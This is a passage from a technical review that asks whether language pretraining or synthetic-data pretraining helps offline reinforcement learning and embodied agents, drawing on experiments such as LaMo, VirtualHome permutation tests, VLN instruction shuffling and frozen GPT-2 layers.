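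For pretraining, the researchers generated random transitions among 100 states and 100 actions. They gave each state a fixed random vector of the same length as the robot's real measurements, and each action one of the same length as its real commands. They then trained the network to predict the next state's vector. This took 100,000 updates, or about four minutes, and was followed by a million updates of ordinary CQL training.

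CQL without pretraining averages 78.0 over the 12 datasets. Pretraining on the random transitions raises this to 84.9 with 100 states and actions, and to 85.6 with 1,000. Pretraining on IID data with 100 states gives 83.7, only 1.2 points less than the random transitions at the same size. About two thirds of the largest gain comes from two medium-expert datasets, HalfCheetah, which rises from 35.9 to 66.2, and Hopper, which rises from 59.3 to 88.1. Additional ordinary training did not help CQL, though it did help the Decision Transformer.

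All runs with a given kind of pretraining data used the same pretrained network, so the 1.2-point difference between structured and IID data is hard to interpret. The gain over no pretraining is much better supported, because networks pretrained with other temperatures, numbers of states and numbers of updates all scored above the 78.0 obtained without pretraining.

*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* offers a partial explanation of why IID data works almost as well. Suppose the same state and action occur three times in the pretraining data, and one coordinate of the next state is −0.6, then 0, then 0.9. The network must give the same prediction each time, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean, 0.1. In general, if $\Delta(s,a)$ is the list of next states that followed $(s,a)$, the best prediction is their centroid:

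$$x^*(s,a) = \arg\min_x \sum_{s' \in \Delta(s,a)} \|x - s'\|^2 = \frac{1}{|\Delta(s,a)|}\sum_{s' \in \Delta(s,a)} s'$$

Pretraining therefore amounts to learning one centroid for each pair of state and action, if the network is flexible enough. The centroids differ when the data is structured, but with IID data they move closer together as the amount of data grows, and in the limit the ideal network gives the same output for every input. Since pretraining on either kind of data helps, the researchers conclude that CQL is largely insensitive to how far apart the centroids are.

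The argument explains what the network learns, but not why learning to output a constant should help a robot run. The contrast between IID and structured data is also weak, because the transition probabilities are nearly uniform here as well. The data contains at most about a hundred examples of each pair on average. A rough calculation suggests that, with so few examples, the centroids of the IID data vary by chance more than three times as much as the true centroids of the structured data. The two datasets are therefore almost the same, so similar scores are to be expected. A temperature of 0.01 gives a better contrast because it makes the next state fairly predictable. At that temperature the score drops to 79.4, so pretraining was less useful when there was more structure to learn.

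Pretraining the CQL network to copy its input, however, added only 0.8 points, so pretraining on just any task isn't enough.

### What IID data rules out

IID data has neither meaning nor relations between positions, so a gain from pretraining on it is evidence against both linguistic content and sequence structure as the explanation. No pattern of attention lowers the loss on this data, so pretraining does not teach a network to attend three positions back or to match a bracket with its partner. If a transformer had to learn such patterns to benefit from pretraining, its score with IID data should have stayed at about 67.7, but it reached 71.3. CQL also improved, although its network could not have used such patterns.

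The remaining explanation is that pretraining makes optimisation easier. It may do this by changing the scale of the signals inside the network, which *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* investigates through layer normalisation, the step that rescales them. The synthetic-data experiments give only indirect hints. During fine-tuning, pretrained weights changed direction less than random ones did. Among the pretrained networks, the one trained on Wikipedia changed least and scored lowest, while the one trained on Markov chains changed most and scored highest. Perhaps pretraining on Wikipedia produces weights that are harder to change.

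Pretraining on Wikipedia might teach a small network something useful but also make its weights harder to adapt, which would cancel the benefit. Equal scores therefore do not prove that two kinds of pretraining affect the network in the same way. The robot tasks also hardly depend on memory, so they are a poor test of whether learning sequence structure helps.

### A larger network with frozen layers

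LaMo seems to support the opposite conclusion. It freezes GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and trains small added matrices $B$ and $A$, so that each attention matrix $W_0$ becomes $W_0 + BA$. Small feedforward networks usually replace the linear input projections, and training still includes some text. About 3.5 million parameters are trainable in total.

*Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* attributes LaMo's lead over the Decision Transformer to what the language model learned in pretraining, but the two also differ in many other ways. The paper's appendix has a much better control, LaMo with random frozen weights instead of GPT-2's. The sparse-reward tasks are Kitchen, in which a robot has to arrange kitchen items in a required way, and Reacher2d, in which an arm reaches for a target. The dense-reward tasks are Hopper,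 HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

| Tasks | Decision Transformer | LaMo with random weights | LaMo with GPT-2 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward, 9 settings | 23.3 | 31.6 | 36.7 |
| Dense reward, 12 settings | 44.0 | 54.0 | 58.8 |

Nearly two thirds of LaMo's advantage remains without any pretraining. The researchers found it surprising that random weights work so well, and suggest that the larger model, the deeper embeddings and the added matrices account for it. GPT-2's weights add about five points in each group of tasks. With only three seeds, the standard errors of these two differences are about 1.5 and 0.9, so the gain is probably real. On the dense-reward tasks, about three quarters of it comes from Hopper, and HalfCheetah doesn't improve.

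These five points are better evidence for reusable computation than anything in the synthetic-data experiments, because both versions of LaMo keep their layers frozen. They do not show whether the useful part of GPT-2's weights depends on language.

The LaMo researchers pretrained two more networks of GPT-2's design on WikiText. One, an early-stopped model, trained on normal text for 100,000 steps. The other trained on randomly shuffled text, so it could learn which words are common but very little about their order. Given the opening of a sentence, it continued with a string of commas and words like "the", "of" and "to". Shuffled text is therefore the closest to IID data of anything in the LaMo experiments.

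Both networks were competitive with the Decision Transformer and fell short of LaMo on some tasks. The researchers took this as early support for the idea that a model with better language ability transfers better to motor control. This support is weak, partly because they present the results only as learning curves, without scores. LaMo's weights also come from OpenAI's GPT-2, which was trained on much more text from a different corpus, so LaMo differs from the shuffled network in more than shuffling. The fair comparison is between normal and shuffled WikiText, and the researchers draw no conclusion from it. Matching the Decision Transformer also means little, because LaMo outperforms it even without pretraining.

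On Atari, LaMo with ImageGPT's weights averaged 113.6, close to the Decision Transformer's 117.7 but far below the 165.6 of LaMo with GPT-2's weights. The researchers see this as evidence that skill at modelling sequences is what transfers. But they did not test random weights on Atari, so we don't know whether ImageGPT's weights helped or hurt. The ImageGPT version failed completely in one of six settings, Pong with a tenth of the data, and otherwise did about as well as the Decision Transformer or somewhat better. Its very low score of 3.7 on the robots apparently resulted from how the network was adapted as well as what it had learned.

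### Size or task

GPT-2's weights help LaMo, while pretraining on Wikipedia does little for a small Decision Transformer. Differences between tasks do not explain this, because both sets of experiments include Hopper medium with all of its data. On that dataset, Wikipedia pretraining added 0.2 points to the three-layer network's score, while GPT-2's weights added 9.6 to LaMo's. Freezing the pretrained weights isn't essential either. In the LaMo experiments, a version of GPT-2 with all weights fine-tuned scored 75.4 on the same dataset, compared with 60.9 for the Decision Transformer.

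The amount of recorded data is also a poor explanation. LaMo's lead over the Decision Transformer grows as recordings become scarce, but the part due to pretraining does not grow consistently. Averaged over the three robots, using GPT-2's weights instead of random ones adds 7.7 points with 0.5% of the data, 2.1 with 1%, 5.4 with 10% and 4.3 with all of it.

Network size is a better explanation, as Reid and colleagues' comparison of sizes suggested. Takagi's clear gain on Hopper also came from a network of GPT-2's size. But GPT-2 medium was only slightly better than the small version on some tasks, and LLaMA, a larger language model from Meta, brought no substantial improvement. The effect of size also can't be separated from that of the corpus, since nobody trained the three-layer network on GPT-2's text.

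The missing experiment is to pretrain a network of GPT-2's size on Markov chains and on IID data, freeze it, and adapt it as LaMo does. If it matched GPT-2, language would be unnecessary at that size too. The results so far are compatible with a small network needing only a good starting point and a larger one also reusing something from text.

### Brackets, music and artificial languages

Researchers in language processing had earlier asked whether pretraining on sequences other than natural language helps with language tasks. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, pretrained on music and code, while Ri and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, used invented languages. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* cites both among studies in which such pretraining improved performance on language tasks. Invented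 languages let the experimenter choose which properties of real language to imitate, such as nesting, without including its vocabulary.

Jiang and colleagues pretrain on a broader range of data, which they call procedural because simple algorithms generate it. It includes balanced brackets, lists for the network to sort or reverse, and a cellular automaton, in which a row of zeros and ones changes by a fixed rule. On one test, a small transformer receives 30 pairs of keys and values followed by one of the keys, and must return the matching value. It succeeds 10% of the time when it starts from random weights and 98% of the time after pretraining on brackets. Different kinds of data help with different skills, and the cellular automaton, for example, helps with adding numbers whose digits are in reverse order.

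Shuffling the elements within each pretraining sequence reduced performance to that of a network without pretraining. Pretraining on IID data still helped the robots, however, and the difference between the tasks probably explains why. To look up a value, a network must find an earlier position by its content, and pretraining on brackets may teach it how. A network controlling a walking robot has little need for that skill. Sequence structure can therefore matter a great deal when the task requires it, and the robots' good results without it are partly due to the kind of task they perform.

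The benefit extends to ordinary text. Jiang and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on procedural data before the usual training. The procedural data made up only 0.1 to 0.3% of the tokens, but the models then needed 55% of the usual data to reach the same loss on web text, 67% on code and 86% on informal mathematics. The researchers reset the token embeddings between the two stages, so nothing specific to the symbols could carry over. A language model can apparently learn part of what it normally learns from text faster from data with no subject matter.

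### From trajectories to language

If language and trajectories share useful structure, pretraining on trajectories should also help with language tasks. Zhang and colleagues pretrained three-layer Decision Transformers on 11 sets of trajectories from the walking robots and mazes. They then fine-tuned the transformer layers on six language tasks, including judging the sentiment of a sentence and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing or whether one sentence follows from another.

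Random weights averaged 64.1% accuracy, and pretraining on Wikipedia raised this to 67.4%. The 11 models pretrained on trajectories averaged between 63.7% and 65.5%, and nine of them beat random weights. The best trajectory model's improvement over random weights was a little over 40% of the improvement from Wikipedia.

The improvement in the average overstates the benefit of pretraining on trajectories, because most of it comes from two of the six tasks, WNLI and RTE. Both are yes-or-no tasks on which random weights and trajectory models score close to the 50% expected from guessing. On the other four tasks together, the best trajectory model scores 72.1%, compared with 72.0% for random weights and 74.0% for pretraining on Wikipedia. Of these four, only the task on pairs of questions shows a fairly consistent gain, of up to 1.5 points. On the sentiment task, every trajectory model does worse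 than random weights.

Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the trajectories by swapping elements of the same kind, such as states with states, by mixing up the positions of returns, states and actions, or by doing both. Doing both to one Walker2d dataset lowered the average from 65.4% to 64.5%, and nearly all of the drop came from WNLI. Doing both to a maze dataset raised the average from 65.8% to 66.0%. The researchers conclude that order can influence the result but that its exact role needs more study. In these results, order made no reliable difference, and there was little gain for it to explain.

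## Renaming and scrambling what the agent reads

An agent that reads its goals in English is a fairer test of whether meaning helps than a walking robot that receives no words. *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* fine-tuned GPT-2 to do chores in a simulated house, and pretraining made it better at chores that combined familiar things in new ways. When the researchers replaced every word with an arbitrary one, the agent did just as well once it had enough demonstrations, so nearly all of the gain in that case seems independent of what the words mean. The evidence is thinner when demonstrations are few, which is when meaning should help most.

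### Chores in a simulated house

VirtualHome is a 3D simulation of furnished homes. A typical task is to put two apples and a pancake in the fridge. The agent perceives only the objects in view, and each action is a verb and an object, such as "grab" and "apple". Tasks have up to ten parts, and the agent succeeds only if it completes all of them within 70 steps.

The agent learned by imitation. A planning program with access to information hidden from the agent produced 20,000 demonstrations, and fine-tuning minimised

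$$-\sum_t \ln \pi(a_{t+1} \mid g, h_t, o_t)$$

where $a_{t+1}$ is the planner's next action, $g$ the goal, $h_t$ the history of actions and $o_t$ the current observation.

GPT-2 receives only the goal and the history as ordinary text, in English sentences built from templates. For each object in view, the policy averages the embeddings of the tokens in the object's name, attaches a code for its state (open, clean and so on) and six numbers for its position, and passes all of this through newly trained layers. Another new layer turns the average of GPT-2's outputs into action probabilities, whereas later language-model agents act by writing words.

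Familiar test tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrations but start from different states. New tasks pair things that the training goals never paired. For example, plates and fridges both appear in training goals, but no training goal involves putting a plate in the fridge.

### One goal in three encodings

The researchers gave the agent the same tasks in three encodings. Here is the goal of putting one fork on the table in each of them (the integers are invented for illustration):

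| Encoding | What the network receives | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| English | put one fork on the table | GPT-2's own |
| Permuted vocabulary | brought wise character trees fine yet | GPT-2's own, attached to the wrong words |
| Integer indices | 12, 4, 31, 9, 2, 17 | New, trained from scratch |

The permuted vocabulary always represents "fork" with the vector that GPT-2 learned for "character", while indices represent it with a vector that had no meaning before fine-tuning. The transformer layers start from GPT-2's weights in all three cases.

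These are the success rates on new tasks, in percent:

| Demonstrations | English | Permuted | Indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 500 | 22.2 | 18.6 | 18.0 |
| 1,000 | 26.8 | 27.0 | 18.8 |
| 5,000 | 46.0 | 47.2 | 45.5 |
| 10,000 | 58.2 | 55.8 | 54.6 |
| 20,000 | 58.2 | 58.8 | 57.8 |

With 20,000 demonstrations, the encoding makes no visible difference. With fewer, the researchers consider English the most efficient, citing its lead of about four points at 500. But each score is based on 500 test tasks, so its standard error is up to about two points, and the standard error of a difference between two scores is up to about three. English leads permuted text by 3.6 points at 500 demonstrations and trails it by 0.2 at 1,000. Averaged over all six rows, permuted text scores 1.0 point below English and indices score 3.2 below. These averages have a standard error of about 1.1,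 so the gap for permuted text could be chance, while the gap for indices is probably real.

With 1,000 demonstrations, permuted text scores 27.0 and indices score 18.8. Lost meaning can't explain this gap, because neither encoding gives the network the right embedding for a word like "fork". Perhaps GPT-2's embeddings are better scaled or better spaced than newly initialised ones, even when they belong to the wrong words, and this makes optimisation easier. But the two encodings score about the same with 500 demonstrations, so I would not conclude much from the gap.

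### What the pretrained weights add

The researchers also changed the network itself, with English text and 20,000 demonstrations throughout:

| Version | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 87.6 | 58.2 |
| Random starting weights | 90.8 | 47.0 |
| Pretrained, with averaged inputs | 74.0 | 2.0 |
| Pretrained, with frozen weights | 51.2 | 17.0 |

The abstract reports a 43.6% improvement on new goals, but that figure compares GPT-2 with recurrent and feedforward networks, which differ from it in design as well as in pretraining. The proper control is the randomly initialized model in the second row. The pretrained model scored 11.2 points higher than this control on new tasks and slightly lower on familiar ones.

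To find out how much of the 11.2 points depends on meaning, we need a fourth score, for a network that starts from random weights and reads permuted text. The researchers did not report one, but we can use 47.0, the score for random weights on English, because the expected score is the same for both kinds of text. In a network with random embeddings, "fork" and "character" both start as random vectors from the same distribution. Permuting the vocabulary only changes which word gets which vector, and every assignment was equally likely to begin with.

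This argument holds only if the embeddings were random. *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* says the run learned the policy network's parameters from scratch, and it treats the embedding layer as part of the pretrained model. The natural reading is that the embeddings were random too, although the paper never mentions them separately.

Let $S$ be the success rate on new tasks, with the starting weights and the kind of text in brackets. The gain then splits into two parts:

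$$\underbrace{S(\text{pre, English}) - S(\text{random})}_{58.2-47.0\,=\,11.2} = \underbrace{S(\text{pre, English}) - S(\text{pre, permuted})}_{58.2-58.8\,=\,-0.6} + \underbrace{S(\text{pre, permuted}) - S(\text{random})}_{58.8-47.0\,=\,11.8}$$

The part that depends on having the right words is −0.6 points, or practically zero, and the part that remains after the permutation is 11.8 points. When indices replace the permuted text, the two parts are 0.4 and 10.8. If the random start kept GPT-2's embeddings, the baseline would change but the −0.6 would not, because it comes from comparing two pretrained networks.

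Based on the number of test tasks, the −0.6 estimate has a standard error of about three points, so meaning could still contribute several points. The five seeds also appear to be five batches of 100 test tasks for each model. If so, the published spreads leave out variation between training runs. The total gain of 11.2 points is too large to be explained by the sampling of test tasks, though it could still partly reflect variation between training runs.

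With 20,000 demonstrations, the network can relearn what each label stands for. But the network with random weights was trained on the same demonstrations and scored only 47.0, so relearning the labels does not by itself produce the gain. Fine-tuning might still teach the early layers to treat the vector for "character" as a fork, and the later layers could then apply whatever GPT-2 had learned about forks. In that case the gain would come from linguistic content even though the words were wrong. Renaming the inputs can't rule this out, since it leaves all of the transformer layers in place.

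The split can't be computed at 500 demonstrations because nobody reported how a random start does with so little data. English beats permuted text by 3.6 points there, which would put the right words' share at 86% of a 4.2-point total gain if a random start scored 18, or 25% of a 14.2-point gain if it scored 8.

Both the pretrained and the randomly initialised networks learned the familiar chores, so slow or unstable training does not explain why the random start failed on new tasks. It seems to have found a solution that generalised less well. Pretraining apparently gave the network a better inductive bias, meaning a tendency towards some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. That is more consistent with a benefit from sequence structure than from faster optimisation, though different starting weights can also lead training to different solutions for reasons unrelated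 to anything learned.

### Averaged inputs, frozen weights and learning from reward

The version with averaged inputs combined the goal's embeddings into one vector, and did the same for the history and the observation. Success on new tasks fell to 2.0%, probably because averaging erases which object goes where. "Put the plate in the fridge and the apple on the table" contains the same words as "put the apple in the fridge and the plate on the table", so both have the same average. The network can often infer the right pairing from the demonstrations on familiar tasks, but not on new tasks, whose pairings it wasn't trained on.

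The researchers take this result as evidence that generalisation depends partly on a transformer's ability to process sequences. The inference is fair, but it concerns the input, not the pretraining. They did not test averaged inputs on a model with random weights, so the result can't show that pretraining on text gave GPT-2 a useful skill in processing sequences.

Freezing GPT-2's weights lowered success on new tasks to 17.0%, far below the 47.0% of a network trained from scratch. The small trainable parts around GPT-2 could not extract enough of whatever it knew about plates and fridges to do the chores reliably. As with ChibiT, there is no frozen random network for comparison.

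All of these policies imitated an expert. The researchers also tried learning without one, on easier tasks with a single part. PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from reward by trial and error, never succeeded, even with the same main policy network as the imitation agent. Reward was evidently too rare for a language model to be enough. The agent did learn when the researchers let it act, relabeled its failures with goals it had happened to achieve, and trained it to imitate those attempts. This reached 46.7% on familiar tasks and 25.5% on new ones. Starting PPO from that policy raised these to 53.7% and 27.8%. The renaming and random-start tests cover only the agents trained on expert demonstrations.

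### A grid in words or in numbers

The third encoding test used BabyAI, a world of coloured objects on a grid, with instructions such as "put the blue key next to the purple ball". The agent sees a square of 49 tiles. In the text version, GPT-2 reads a description of each tile, such as "purple ball" or "grey wall". In the other version, new convolutional layers, a type common in image processing, turn numerical codes for the tiles into 49 vectors. Both versions keep the instruction in English, so they differ only in how the agent perceives its surroundings.

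| Demonstrations | Text, average of four tasks | Convolutional, average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.6 | 51.2 |
| 500 | 90.9 | 74.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 96.2 |
| 5,000 | 99.5 | 99.3 |

With 500 demonstrations, the text version succeeds 93.0% of the time at putting one object next to another, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional version. This is a large gap, though the researchers describe text as slightly better with less data. Known words for colours and objects may help here, but the convolutional version also has to train new layers from scratch, which takes data regardless of what the words mean. Permuting the vocabulary would have separated these two explanations, but the researchers did that only in VirtualHome.

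### What a fixed permutation leaves intact

Under a permutation $\pi$, two positions hold the same label exactly when they held the same word before:

$$x_i = x_j \iff \pi(x_i) = \pi(x_j)$$

A great deal survives. If the goal mentions milk and the agent sees milk, the two labels still match. The order of the words is unchanged. Goals also keep their composition: "put one fork on the table" and "put one apple on the table" still differ in one place only, and the network can learn what that place does. The new tasks in VirtualHome require just this, because they put familiar labels into new combinations. (The labels also still mark the categories that people chose when they built the simulation.)

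Attention maps from the English version hint at how the policy uses these regularities. One head in an early layer attends to the objects in the goal, such as a wine glass, and another in a late layer attends to the object of the next action, such as milk. Such matching could work as well with arbitrary labels. The researchers offer the maps only as an intuition, and they found no interpretable pattern in some layers.

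A permutation can also do accidental damage, because embeddings partly reflect word frequency and a common word like "the" may end up with the embedding of a very rare one. *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models* (2021), a study of language tasks, addresses this by swapping words for others of similar frequency. It also trains and tests non-pretrained models on the scrambled text, a baseline missing from VirtualHome.

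Other ways of scrambling remove different things:

| Change | What survives | What goes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed permutation | Identity, repetition, order, composition | The link to what pretraining taught about each word |
| New labels in every episode | Repetition and order within the episode | That link, and identity from one episode to the next |
| Shuffled word order | Which words occur, and their usual embeddings | Order, and often which object goes where |
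| Wrong description for each situation | Fluent, meaningful text | The match between text and situation |
| One arbitrary code per whole text | Whether two texts are identical | Words, order and any similarity between texts |

Assigning new labels in every episode would be a much harder test than a fixed permutation. The agent could still match the milk in its goal to the milk in view, but it couldn't learn across episodes that milk is usually in the fridge, because milk would have a different label each time. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) applies this idea to language modelling. Each token gets a new random vector for every training sequence and keeps it for that whole sequence, so the model has to infer the token's role from context. The VirtualHome experiments kept every label fixed across episodes.

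### Shuffled and mismatched directions

The best evidence on scrambled word order comes from agents that follow directions through photographed houses. In *Does VLN Pretraining Work with Nonsensical or Irrelevant Instructions?*, Zhu, Singh and colleagues (2023) pretrained two such agents on routes paired with instructions, fine-tuned them on human instructions, and tested them in unfamiliar houses. A model that describes routes generated most of the pretraining instructions. The study shows how much an agent needs the wording to make sense, but not what GPT-2 learned from the web, because this pretraining used navigation data rather than general text.

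| Instructions in pretraining | HAMT | VLN-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8 | 54.7 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 58.1 | 55.8 |
| All words shuffled | 55.9 | 54.0 |
| Wrong instructions, assigned at random | 51.8 | 54.2 |
| Wrong instructions, assigned in blocks | 49.0 | 50.9 |
| Empty instructions | 27.2 | 28.7 |
| No pretraining | 45.8 | 44.3 |

HAMT's results are easier to interpret because it starts from random weights. VLN-BERT starts from a model already trained on images and text, so its last row lacks that model's weights too. Pretraining adds 12.0 points to HAMT's success rate, and 10.1 of them remain when all the words are shuffled during pretraining. When Zhu and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning instructions, HAMT still reached 50.0% on test instructions in normal order.

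Shuffling words within sentences did make the agent worse at filling in missing words during pretraining, where its accuracy fell from 73.7% to 49.7%. Its accuracy at predicting the next move hardly changed, at 73.8% compared with 73.1%. The agent can apparently recognise a route past a blue couch and a brick wall from the words "couch", "blue", "brick" and "wall" in any order.

Meaning still seems to have played a part. A shuffled instruction still names the right objects, and wrong instructions removed at least half of HAMT's gain. This suggests that the match between words and scenes matters in a way that grammar does not. The remaining gain probably comes from the routes themselves, since part of the pretraining uses only images. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the number of routes matters more than the quality of the instructions.

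Surprisingly, pretraining with empty instructions gave a far worse result than no pretraining. Zhu and colleagues think that training on empty text does more damage to the part of the network that processes language than fine-tuning can repair. With instructions for half of the routes, HAMT recovered to 56.0%.

Agents with similar scores can also behave somewhat differently. Two HAMT agents with ordinary pretraining but different seeds both succeed or both fail on about 86% of test instructions. For an agent pretrained on fully shuffled text and an ordinary one, the figure is 78%, so the two succeed on somewhat different routes.

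Word order may matter little for following directions through a house. In *ESI* (2026), by contrast, a robot must place the same digits in the same final arrangement, but in the order given by the instruction, so it could not work out what to do from a shuffled instruction.

### Where recognising the text is enough

Text adventures allow a much harsher kind of renaming. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, trained an agent by reinforcement learning on 12 such games, and then replaced each whole observation and action with a hash, an arbitrary code computed from the text. The code selects a fixed random vector, so two texts that differ by a single word look unrelated. The agent with hashes ended with an average of 25% of the available points, and the agent that read the text with 21%. Hashing lowered the final score in only one game, Zork I. This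 shows that the games require very little understanding. The agent trains and is tested in the same game and chooses from a list of valid actions, so it can do well by recognising a situation and remembering which actions earned points. No pretrained model took part, so the test can't show what pretraining contributes or where its benefits come from. But it does suggest that a high score for a pretrained model in this setting would be poor evidence that the model used the meaning of the text.

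*Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (2022) extended the idea by giving the text-reading agent an extra hash, computed from its current location and the latest descriptions of all locations. This raised scores by 29%, presumably because the hash identified the agent's place in the game more exactly.

Memory is less useful in a different game. Yao and colleagues took text encoders trained on Zork I, held them fixed and trained the rest of the agent on Zork III. The agent using hashes, which carry nothing over from Zork I, scored about 0.3 out of 7, and the agent using the ordinary encoder scored lower. An agent whose encoder was also trained to identify which action had led from one observation to the next scored about 1. So reading can help in a new game, but an encoder trained only for reward did not help in this one.

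An agent most needs to know what words mean when the words are new to it. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (2020), an agent learned to put one object on another from template commands that used only 19 different words. The researchers then tested it on synonyms and on instructions that people gave in their own words, which used 180 different words. An agent that has learned "cup" can follow a request for a "mug" only if something outside its training on the task connects the two words, and a permuted vocabulary would remove that connection. In VirtualHome, the objects and places in the new goals had all appeared in training goals, so the agent never had to rely on such a connection.

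## Replacing the weights and looking inside the network

Renaming words and changing the pretraining data show how much of a gain depends on meaning, but not what the network carries over from pretraining. To study that, researchers have frozen pretrained weights, replaced them with random ones, and measured how fine-tuning changes them. Frozen language layers do some useful computation even on images and arithmetic, which easier optimisation can't fully explain. In the robot experiments, GPT-2's weights have their most striking advantage where a network with random weights fails to learn at all, which looks more like easier optimisation.

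### Frozen language layers on images and arithmetic

In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze the attention and feedforward layers of the 12-layer GPT-2 and applied it to tasks unrelated to text. They trained only new input and output layers, the position embeddings, and the scales and offsets in the layer normalisation before each attention or feedforward layer. On one image task, these parts contain about 106,000 of the network's 124 million parameters. Each trained part works on one position at a time, so information can travel between positions only through the attention that GPT-2 learned from text.

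None of the seven tasks involves an agent or a reward. In bit memory, the network receives five strings of 1,000 bits, then one of the five again with about half its bits hidden, and has to restore the hidden bits. In XOR, it compares two strings of five bits and marks where they differ. In ListOps, it evaluates nested expressions such as max(4, 3, min(2, 3)). In MNIST and CIFAR-10, it classifies small images, which it receives in patches. A harder version of CIFAR-10 supplies each image as 1,024 grey pixels, one at a time. The last task is to identify a protein's fold from its amino acid sequence.

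Lu and colleagues compared GPT-2's frozen layers with frozen random ones. They also tried layers pretrained on the bit memory task, and random layers with the same mean and standard deviation as GPT-2's. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Task | Random | GPT-2 | GPT-2's statistics only | Pretrained on bit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 75.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| XOR | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
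| ListOps | 34.3 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 35.4 |
| MNIST | 91.7 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.7 | 68.2 | 56.5 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel by pixel | 36.1 | 38.6 | 33.1 | 36.7 |
| Protein folds | 9.3 | 12.7 | 11.0 | 7.8 |

GPT-2's layers beat random layers on every task except XOR, which both solve. Linguistic content is very unlikely to be the reason, since nothing links a patch of an image to a word. The pretraining data still makes some difference. Layers pretrained on bit strings come close to GPT-2 on MNIST, but they are only slightly better than random layers on CIFAR-10 and worse on proteins.

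Matching the statistics of GPT-2's weights recovers 76% of pretraining's gain on ListOps, 87% on MNIST and half on proteins, but it does worse than ordinary random weights on both versions of CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues concluded that a simple change to the initial weights can't recover the benefit of pretraining. That fits the CIFAR-10 results, but on ListOps and MNIST the statistics alone recover most of the benefit.

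The best evidence that GPT-2's attention does something useful comes from shallower networks. With only the first two layers, GPT-2 reaches 36% on ListOps, compared with 16% for a random network. With six layers, the gap narrows to 38% versus 35%. In a stricter test, the researchers trained only the output layer, so only the frozen layers could combine the elements of an expression. Twelve GPT-2 layers then reached 33%, and twelve random layers reached 17%. The pretrained layers apparently bring distant elements together in fewer steps, which is a form of sequence structure, although better-scaled signals could also explain part of the advantage.

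### The learning rate can reverse the ranking

Lu and colleagues also made the larger claim that a frozen GPT-2 performs about as well as a transformer trained in full on each task. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* that this result depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Lu and colleagues had used a rate of 0.001 on all tasks but one, apparently with a single seed, and had taken some of their scores for fully trained networks from other papers.

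Rothermel and colleagues reran four tasks with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. They used separate validation data to pick the best rate for each version of the network, and averaged results over three seeds. They also fixed ListOps, because the original code cut off long expressions and dropped the closing brackets, which made many of them impossible to solve.

| Version | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, pixel by pixel |
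|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-2, frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random, fully trained | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-2, fully trained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Frozen GPT-2 layers still beat frozen random layers on all four tasks, so a badly chosen learning rate doesn't explain their advantage. But a network trained in full from random weights does better than a frozen GPT-2 on every task, by 7 to 12 points on three of them. When all the weights can change, pretraining clearly helps only on pixel-by-pixel CIFAR-10, where it adds 5.8 points. It adds 0.3 on MNIST, and on the other two tasks the pretrained network does slightly worse, by margins within the noise.

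Pretraining also sped up training on three of the four tasks. On the pixel task, the pretrained network needed 53,000 updates to match the frozen GPT-2's best accuracy, while the random one needed 180,000. On ListOps, the pretrained network was slower, needing 190,000 updates while the random one needed 100,000.

The original learning rate of 0.001 is just below the point where the accuracy of fully trained networks collapses. Any lower rate would have reversed the ranking on the pixel task, and on ListOps each rate tested between 0.00001 and 0.001 gives a different ranking. On MNIST, frozen GPT-2's lead over frozen random layers fell from 6.3 points in the original experiment to 0.5 in the rerun, while on the pixel task it grew from 2.5 to 10.5. The two studies also differ in other settings, but a single shared learning rate can evidently make pretraining look better or worse than it is.

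This is probably because pretrained and random weights differ in scale and arrangement, so an update that suits one can be too large or too small for the other. A fair comparison requires tuning the learning rate separately, and with equal effort, for each set of starting weights. This matters more for the robots than for the household policy without pretraining, which learned the familiar chores as well as GPT-2 did. Even there, the learning rate can affect how well a network generalises.

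### GPT-2 and a random network on three robots

Takagi compared GPT-2, ImageGPT and a random network of GPT-2's size on the medium datasets of the three walking robots. Unlike Reid and colleagues, Takagi left out the extra loss terms, so GPT-2 and the random network differ only in their starting weights. Takagi trained all three networks at a learning rate of 0.0001, without tuning it separately for each.

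On Hopper, GPT-2 scored 79.5 and the random network scored 67.7. On the other robots they scored about the same. GPT-2 scored 48.4 on HalfCheetah, compared to 48.6 for the random network, and 71.2 on Walker2d, compared to 71.0. These figures come from the best checkpoints of two seeds. Most of the analysis of the networks' internals uses one seed, though an appendix repeats several of the measurements with a second. Takagi warns that the claims need checking with many more seeds and more varied data.

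Takagi first measured how much fine-tuning changes each layer's activations, meaning the numbers it produces for a given input. Let $X$ contain a layer's activations for 100 samples before fine-tuning and $Y$ those for the same samples afterwards, with one row per sample and each column centred on zero. Their similarity, called linear CKA, is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

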